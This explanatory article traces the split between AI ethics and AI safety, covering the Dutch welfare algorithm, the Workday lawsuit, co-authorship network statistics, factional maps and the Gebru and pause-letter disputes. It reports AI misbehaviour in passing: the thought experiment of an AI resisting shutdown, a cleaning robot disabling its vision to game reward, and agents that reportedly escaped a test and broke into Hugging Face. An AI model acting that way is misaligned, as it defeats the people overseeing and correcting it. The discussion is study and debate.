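# The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

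## Where AI ethics and AI safety came from and what each studies

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who warn about artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. People in AI safety study how more capable systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and how to prevent it. Outsiders often think the two names mean the same thing. The mathematician Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson thought so until a few months before he gave a talk on AI safety in 2022.

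A Dutch welfare scandal is typical of what AI ethics studies. Parents in the Netherlands pay for private daycare and claim the cost back from the government. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced an algorithm to find incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims. It used nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), and it disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality. The authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming too much and ordered them to repay sums that sometimes reached six figures. Thousands of people fell into poverty or deeper into it, couples separated, and some parents died by suicide, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*. Most of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission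 urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

Hiring software raises the same worry. Job applicants sued the US company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools filtered out people who were Black, female, over 40 or disabled. In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the disputed claims go forward, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of them is that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of illness or disability. Workday calls the claims false and cites its testing under its "Responsible AI program". More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and in November Workday asked the judge to break up that group. No court has yet ruled on whether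 the tools discriminated.

The typical concern of AI safety is a system that people cannot stop. Suppose engineers build an AI that plans far better than any human and give it a goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system is still running, so a good enough planner has a reason to keep people from turning it off, even if nobody told it to protect itself. This is a forecast, but milder incidents have happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents had mostly been looking for information on how the testers scored them.

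Both concerns are called "responsible AI", a loose label for what the makers and users of AI systems owe the people those systems affect. The label fits both because, in each case, an organization hands a task to a machine, the machine does damage in doing it, and the people harmed have little power to correct the damage.

### The roots of AI ethics

Scholars asked whom computers serve long before anyone spoke of AI ethics. Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerize the Bank of America in the 1950s, argued that such systems let large institutions reinforce existing hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner argued that technology is not a neutral tool, because the people who develop it gain the most and people who are already badly off are harmed the most. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by whether it comes from society,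 technical limits, or the setting in which people use the system. This tradition gave AI ethics its sociotechnical outlook, which means studying a technology together with the people, institutions and conditions of its use.

Civil rights organizations joined the debate in 2014, when a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP released its Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data during a 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama had just ordered. The signatories called for an end to high-tech profiling and for closer scrutiny of computerized decisions about jobs, health, education and credit. They also wanted people to have more control over their personal data and protection from the effects of inaccurate data. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national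 civil rights groups had never before spoken publicly about what big data meant for disadvantaged communities.

The review ended with a warning that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and a call for technical expertise to stop this. Computer scientists responded with a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. NeurIPS's description of the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, covers how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as good and bad credit risks) can stay accurate without discriminating, and which formal definition of fairness it should meet.

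That second question turned out to be hard. One common definition, demographic parity, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Another, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a lender who predicts repayment perfectly and approves exactly those people satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. Better prediction can't resolve this conflict, so someone has to make a moral and legal choice about which kind of equality matters.

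The workshop and several like it grew into a conference, which first met at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. It was then called FAT* and has been called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency, since 2020. The organizers announced 17 papers and expected more than 450 people, including computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and policymakers. The two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of software that helps a county in Pennsylvania screen calls about child maltreatment. The program also included Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis systems that became one of the field's best-known works.

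AIES, the other main conference that people now associate with AI ethics, initially served both AI ethics and AI safety. It had opened in New Orleans three weeks earlier, founded by two professional associations, AAAI for artificial intelligence and ACM for computing. AAAI/ACM's call for papers covered a wider range of topics, including fairness and transparency, but also value alignment, human-level AI and "controlling AI". The program guide (AAAI/ACM, 2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on extreme risks, among the sponsors. More than 300 people registered and the event sold out, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

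### The roots of AI safety

The fear that machines might escape control is as old as the computer, but AI safety as a field goes back mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces both fields and attributes AI safety's central concern, existential risk, to these two writers. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

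Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form, which rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. A highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing changes to one's goals. Together, they imply that a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal could end up in conflict with humanity without malice. This is why the field is interested in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its makers or users intend.

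The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a machine might know what humans consider wrong and still have no goal that makes it care. The reply seems right, but it establishes only that such a machine is possible. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the framework the way one proves a theorem.

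Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, brought many people into AI safety and later provided much of its funding. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who give heavy weight to effects on people in the far future. Longtermists consider human extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

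Many people in AI safety reject longtermism, although critics often treat the field as longtermism applied to computers. The case for their work does not depend on concern for future generations, because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes. In 2020, the most thorough forecast of the time gave a median estimate of about three decades until transformative AI. Häggström notes that by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and he proposes that everyone stop calling these risks "long-term". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

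AI safety moved from philosophy to engineering in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
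- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, yet the robot has to learn from occasional feedback to throw out candy wrappers and keep lost phones.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: what the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

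These problems are harder than they look. In the vase example, designers cannot list everything the robot must leave alone, so they might instead penalize the distance d(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state *s*ᵢ and its initial state *s*₀. That would give the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

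Amodei and colleagues avoided focusing on superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussions. They also wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy and security. Roytburg and Miller nonetheless see the agenda as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fears turned into engineering tasks, with the broken vase as a milder version of the paperclip machine. Both descriptions are fair, because the five problems arise in ordinary software and become more dangerous as it gets more capable.

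Company teams took up the agenda quickly. DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for several of these problems. The two learning algorithms they tested became good at collecting the visible reward, but both failed where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to detect the difference. OpenAI also built safety teams, as did Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah helped found in 2021. In November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

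### The same words with different meanings

Safety and ethics researchers can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Safety researchers call a system aligned if it does what its makers or users intend, while ethics researchers ask whose intentions those are and whose interests they serve. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice. In the Dutch case, the fraud algorithm was aligned with its users in a narrow sense, because it applied a risk factor that the tax authorities had chosen. A version that followed the authorities' intentions more faithfully would not have helped the parents.

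The two fields also use "harm" differently. In AI ethics it usually means damage to particular people, and who they are matters. Any screening tool rejects some applicants, but the plaintiffs suing Workday allege that its tools reject some groups unfairly. AI safety researchers care most about how large a harm is and whether anyone can undo it. They don't consider extinction less bad because it would affect everyone equally.

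AI ethics and AI safety researchers can approach the same safety failure differently. One program predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the patients needing further care in the records the program learned from. Amodei and colleagues would treat this as an accident caused by poor training data and look for a technical remedy. Crawford and Calo, who discuss the case, would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shaped the records.

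### An early complaint about misplaced fear

In October 2016, six years before ChatGPT, *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research*, by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and the law professor Ryan Calo. Much of the later dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is already in the essay. Crawford and Calo had helped organize four White House workshops on AI that year, and they came away convinced that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. They wrote that there was no agreed method for measuring how those systems affected people over time.

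Crawford and Calo found existing approaches useful but insufficient. Companies complied with rules and fixed problems after a public outcry. Crawford and Calo saw Google's proposed "red button" for halting a runaway system as an example of this approach. Designers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed the system would be built anyway. Thought experiments about superintelligence, or about whom a driverless car should kill, left out more ordinary questions, such as whether money spent on driverless cars would do more good in public transport.

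They wanted "social-systems analysis" instead, which follows a system's effects on everyone involved, from conception through design and use to regulation. Their example was the computer-generated "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the maps made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police and did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would look into the history of the police data, ask people in the neighborhoods about it, and ask whether the police used similar methods to predict misconduct by their own officers.

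Crawford and Calo assert in their essay that hypothetical dangers dominated public debate, but they offer no count of articles, grants or researchers, and they do not show that attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. Their target also differed somewhat from technical safety research, since Amodei and colleagues had expressed similar impatience with talk of superintelligence four months earlier. The two groups disagreed about what to study instead, and Crawford and Calo were already asking governments, foundations and companies to put much more money into the research they proposed.

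## How separate the two communities are and who fits neither

If AI ethics and AI safety are two communities, people in each should work mostly with their own side. Roytburg and Miller tested this in December 2025 by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language technology in general. The other three are FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

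To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". The search found 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on papers they had labeled by hand, the safety keywords let through 41.3% of the papers that did not belong, and the ethics keywords 56%. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each title and abstract and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Its classifications closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 120 papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

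The keywords then determined which side each paper was on:

score = safety keywords found ÷ all keywords found

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, using all of each person's papers together.

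### Who writes with whom

They built a co-authorship network from these papers, linking any two people who had written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people in the same category.

Suppose a network has six authors. Ana, Ben and Cleo work mainly on safety, and each has written with the other two. Dev, Eva and Femi work mainly on ethics. Eva has written with both Dev and Femi, but those two have never written together. Cleo and Dev have one joint paper. Five of the six links stay within a category, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%. Each group's own rate is lower because the link between Cleo and Dev counts once in the overall figure but counts against both groups. Three of the safety authors' four links are with each other (75%), and two of the ethics authors' three links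 are with each other (67%).

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship links are between two people in the same field. The share is 73.5% for links involving safety authors and 68.2% for links involving ethics authors. The two groups are similar in size, so only about half of all links would stay within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps from one author to another. In the example, Ana is four steps from Femi, by way of Cleo, Dev and Eva. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They conclude that the divide lies in how researchers work as well as in what they say about each other.

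### Problems with the figures

In the same data, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics, which fits badly with the idea of two camps. Many researchers may work on both subjects, but the sorting is also crude. A researcher with ten papers on jailbreaking becomes mixed if one of them mentions hate speech, which is on the ethics list. This is more likely the more papers someone writes, and among authors with only one paper, about 9% are mixed.

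Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But by their own definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written together, because a safety keyword in their joint paper would make the ethics author mixed, and an ethics keyword would make the safety author mixed. The links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, using a rule they do not give. The figure probably reflects a real but weaker pattern, in which people who lean toward one side write mostly with others who lean the same way.

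The step counts are also harder to interpret than they seem. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors connect, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors do, so some of the distance between the fields may reflect how scattered ethics research is. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The network does depend heavily on a few people, but this has little to do with the divide. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 86.4% with shuffled labels. A few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, so most paths run through them whatever anyone studies. Roytburg and Miller also found that the share of paths running through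 the top 1% fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But 1% of 4,564 is only about 46 people, all of whom were among the 100 removed, and the share also falls to zero with shuffled labels.

It is also unclear how well the sample represents AI safety. The keyword list includes "explainability" and "testing", and the instructions to the language model gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful text as an example of a safety paper. Researchers can work on such methods without worrying about human extinction. The study also omits preprints (papers posted before or instead of peer review), although much AI safety work is published this way. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include preprints from safety laboratories, and classified 95.4% of papers as not engaging with the other field.

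People who publish on safety topics mostly write with each other, and so do people who publish on ethics topics. Roytburg and Miller don't compare this separation with the separation between other research specialties, so we can't tell from their study whether it is unusual. Specialists in translation software and image recognition, for example, probably also write mostly within their own fields.

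### The case that the binary is false

People who never write together may still agree. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the familiar picture of two camps with opposite beliefs is a caricature. In that picture, ethics people think AI's problems are social and the excitement about it is hype. Safety people think the problems are technical and the excitement is justified, and they get their philosophy from effective altruism.

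Bristow and colleagues think the usual labels are misleading. Like Häggström, they object to calling loss of control "long-term", and bias is hardly a "near-term" problem if it will persist for the foreseeable future. "Ethics" and "safety" also overlap, since discrimination by police software affects the safety of the people police stop, and longtermism is itself a position in ethics.

They mainly argue that people disagree about many separate questions, and that the answers do not come in two fixed sets. These questions include whether AI will soon do most of the work that people are now paid for, whether powerful models are dangerous if anyone can download them, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Someone who expects very capable AI soon, but fears the companies that will own it more than the AI itself, fits neither stereotype. Political views do not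 divide people neatly either, since both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

Bristow and colleagues support this case with examples rather than a survey of how often people combine the answers in unexpected ways, and they concede that many of the answers may correlate with the ethics–safety divide. They also think some of the differences are real. The most basic is over how likely an AI that nobody can control is. Safety researchers generally think someone will eventually be able to build one, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This affects how urgent the problem seems, how people would divide funding, and whether they believe the other side is arguing in good faith.

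The two groups also differ morally. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to the people who are worst off. The groups come from different academic disciplines and often from different social backgrounds. These divisions are real, but the group someone belongs to doesn't determine their views on open models or company power.

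Bristow and colleagues worry that the caricature could come true through "ideological sorting", political scientists' term for the process in which people's opinions on unrelated questions line up with their group's. As sorting advances, fewer people remain who agree with the other side about something and can explain its views to their own. Conflicts over climate change and COVID-19 followed this pattern.

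In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they cannot. Many respondents combined views from both clusters. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The sample is weak, since only about one in ten of the people invited answered and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. The survey also had no category for ethics researchers, so it can't show whether they are mostly in the "tool" cluster.

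### Four dimensions instead of two camps

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) proposed a more precise way to describe what researchers disagree about, splitting the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" work into four dimensions. Writers at the time usually relied on this distinction but used the terms inconsistently. For example, one well-known guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

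- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: does it address well-understood problems or speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it address harms of every size or mainly the largest?

Each dimension is a scale with many positions between the ends. The first two describe what people study, and the other two help explain why they chose it.

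An exchange from 2016 shows how the old terms caused confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who took the warnings seriously, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important early work on the danger was and whether it could achieve anything.

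Separating capabilities from impacts also draws attention to the long-term effects of current AI, which both camps tend to neglect. These effects are neither "near-term" nor "long-term" in the usual sense. For example, today's algorithms might make society irreversibly more unequal, and apps that collect large amounts of personal data might permanently change how much privacy people expect.

The table places five people or groups on the four dimensions. AI Now is a research institute in New York that studies AI's social effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will transform society the way electricity did. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, says this view rejects both utopia and doom. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed AI Now, the Oxford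 centre and their own work on the first two dimensions. The other entries are judgments based on what each group has said about its aims.

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Current | Immediate | Harms already visible | Any size |
| Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda | Current and more advanced | Immediate and later | Problems engineers can test now | Any size |
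| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Current and somewhat better | Medium to long term | Follows from present trends | Fairly large |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Current kinds of AI | Long term | Comparison with past technologies | Large, short of catastrophe |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Current to very advanced | Long term | Accepts speculative questions | Extreme |

AI Now and the Oxford centre look much like the two familiar camps, but the rows between them don't. Amodei and colleagues belong to AI safety but shared the ethics camp's preference for problems that people can study now. Prunkl and Whittlestone look as far ahead as many safety researchers do, but they consider the effects of systems much like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor belong to no camp. Their position is influential, but Justen points out that nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians to promote it.

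The dimensions are not independent, because looking for the largest possible harms usually means accepting speculative questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this trade-off is a central cause of the divide. A question's position can also change over time. AI agents breaking out of a test would have been a question about advanced systems in 2020, but it became one about current systems with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. None of the four dimensions covers who a person thinks should control AI, which has become one of the main political questions about it.

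### Maps of the factions in 2026

Some writers have seen more than two sides in the debate. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) described "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, critics of the industry such as Meredith Whittaker, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Andreessen's position is a form of accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster and with few rules. The security expert Schneier also counted three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*.

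In his guide, which he first presented as a talk for new AI journalists, Justen maps four main tribes: AI safety, AI ethics, the Tech Right and President Trump's populist base. The Tech Right took over much of accelerationism and gained influence in Trump's White House. The populist base distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values.

The map also shows disagreement within AI safety, especially over Anthropic. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical because it builds the technology it warns about. People close to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, tend to see it as the careful company that could set a standard for the rest. Justen thinks AI ethics has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that opposes AI in its current form. He nicknames it "Bluesky AI" after the social network,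 a label that people in AI ethics might not accept. Coefficient Giving funds Justen's employer, as the guide discloses.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), updated in November after the US midterm elections, describes six factions. Four roughly match Justen's. The other two are the Pragmatists, who work on the wording of bills, and the AI Populists, whose supporters include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. In an earlier version, Gage explained that the AI Populists start from the question of who has power, while every other faction starts from what AI is. The AI Populists share many of AI ethics' concerns, such as surveillance and job loss, and use them to organize voters against the concentration of wealth and power.

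The news outlet Transformer, which tracks election spending on AI, still divides the field in two, but along a different line. It sorts campaign groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide the factions. The "pro-safety" side includes a network that received $40 million from Anthropic, but also populist groups that want to make the AI industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it. Company leaders are on both sides, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the main "pro-innovation" network. The AI ethics community spent nothing on the election, so it is on neither side.

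## How the disagreement became a public conflict, 2020 to 2023

Most of the public first heard about the disagreement in the spring of 2023, but much of the resentment goes back to a 2020 dispute at Google that had nothing to do with AI safety.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the Gender Shades audit, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In September 2020, she and the linguist Emily Bender started writing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper surveying known problems with large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google already used such a model in its search engine. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, heard about the draft and told Gebru he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

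A week before Thanksgiving, the executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Gebru recalls that one objection was that the paper painted too bleak a picture, and that the list included no specific edits. She sent a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm the retraction.

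On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once her team was stable enough. In the other, to a mailing list for women at Google's AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. Kacholia replied the next day, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

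Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted her decision to leave. He added that her team had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He also wrote that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

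Both sides agree that Gebru made a conditional offer to leave at a later date. But Google chose the date itself and cited her email to colleagues as a reason, which looks more like a dismissal than an accepted resignation. Google's complaint about the deadline is also weak. Vice reported that Google employees had published internal figures showing that most reviews took place right before a deadline and 41% after it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the paper had 128 citations, and a conference later accepted it. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why.

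By December 15 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents. Simonite's sources said Mitchell had been searching her own email for notes on incidents of discrimination. The FAccT conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Google told its researchers that projects on sensitive topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru later founded an independent laboratory, the DAIR Institute.

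People in AI ethics had seen their colleague Gebru lose her job after criticizing her employer's technology, and they remembered who had supported her. AI safety researchers had not been her opponents in the dispute.

### The pause letter and the authors it cited

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed early, and the letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. It opened by claiming that extensive research had shown AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" to pose profound risks, and the first work it cited as evidence was the *Stochastic Parrots* paper.

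The paper's authors objected within days. Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper implied only that its authors endorsed the sentence citing it. By that standard the citation was a mistake, because the authors thought language models were risky but rejected the idea that the models had anything like human intelligence.

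On March 31 Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The four also distrusted the letter's source, the Future of Life Institute, which they called longtermist and associated with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people (quoted in Axbom, 2023). The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

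Yet the four authors also wrote that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems" that help people tell real media from synthetic media, and had proposed some of them in 2021. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. The overlap extended to the letter's calls for independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators. The letter also warned about propaganda and job losses, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed it while his organization was preparing a complaint against OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

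The letter did not mention discrimination, surveillance or the workers who label training data, all of which mattered to its critics, and it named no group of people that AI was already harming. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

None of the leading laboratories paused. In October the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time with the youth organization Encode Justice. It proposed three US policies to address both current and future harms but got far less attention than the first.

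### What Hinton and Whittaker said

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that spring after a decade to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 2, CNN host Jake Tapper asked him whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru (CNN, 2023). Hinton replied that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to speak out after leaving the company. He then said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

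Meredith Whittaker organized Google employees against a military drone contract and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, which it denies. By 2023 she was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, the interviewer quoted Hinton's phrase to her. Whittaker called it "stunning" that someone would say that harms falling hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers "aren't existential". She said she heard a rich man with investments in AI companies saying "Those aren't existential to me".

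Hinton had made a comparison, but Whittaker replied as if he had made a flat denial. They also used "existential" in different senses, so both could be right. Hinton meant a danger to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker included threats to one person's life or livelihood. The false fraud accusations in the Netherlands were existential in her sense for some of the families, though they posed no danger to the species.

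Whittaker also said Hinton had shown no solidarity when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks to raise concerns, and she called his interviews a "redemption tour". Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that his silence had upset her too. Hinton's answer to Tapper did not really address this complaint, because even if one danger matters more, that is no reason to stay silent when a company punishes someone for studying another.

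Hinton worried about more than machines taking over. On CNN he mentioned the manipulation of elections and wars fought with robots, and he agreed with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that people would use AI for "really evil purposes". In a radio report, Allyn (2023) stressed Hinton's warnings about disinformation. Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought that China would carry on if Americans stopped, and that nobody could easily check whether people had stopped.

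Hinton and Whittaker disagreed more deeply about companies. Hinton thought technology companies were the most likely to work out how to keep AI under control. Whittaker thought the companies' control of the technology was the danger, and that the remedy was for employees to organize and refuse to do harmful work. This disagreement about power would remain even if they agreed on the chance of a machine takeover.

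### The extinction statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter.

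The new statement attracted signatures because it was short, but it left out everything that might have reassured critics. It proposed no policy and named no present harm, whereas the pause letter had at least asked for audits and liability. Several of the statement's best-known signatories also ran companies that were building the technology. Gebru objected that the people warning about AI's dangers had themselves "poured billions of dollars into these companies". Other critics suspected a publicity effort or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Whittaker, speaking in Berlin the following week, said there was no evidence that AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". An editorial in *Nature* that June also asked people to stop talking about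 a future AI doomsday.

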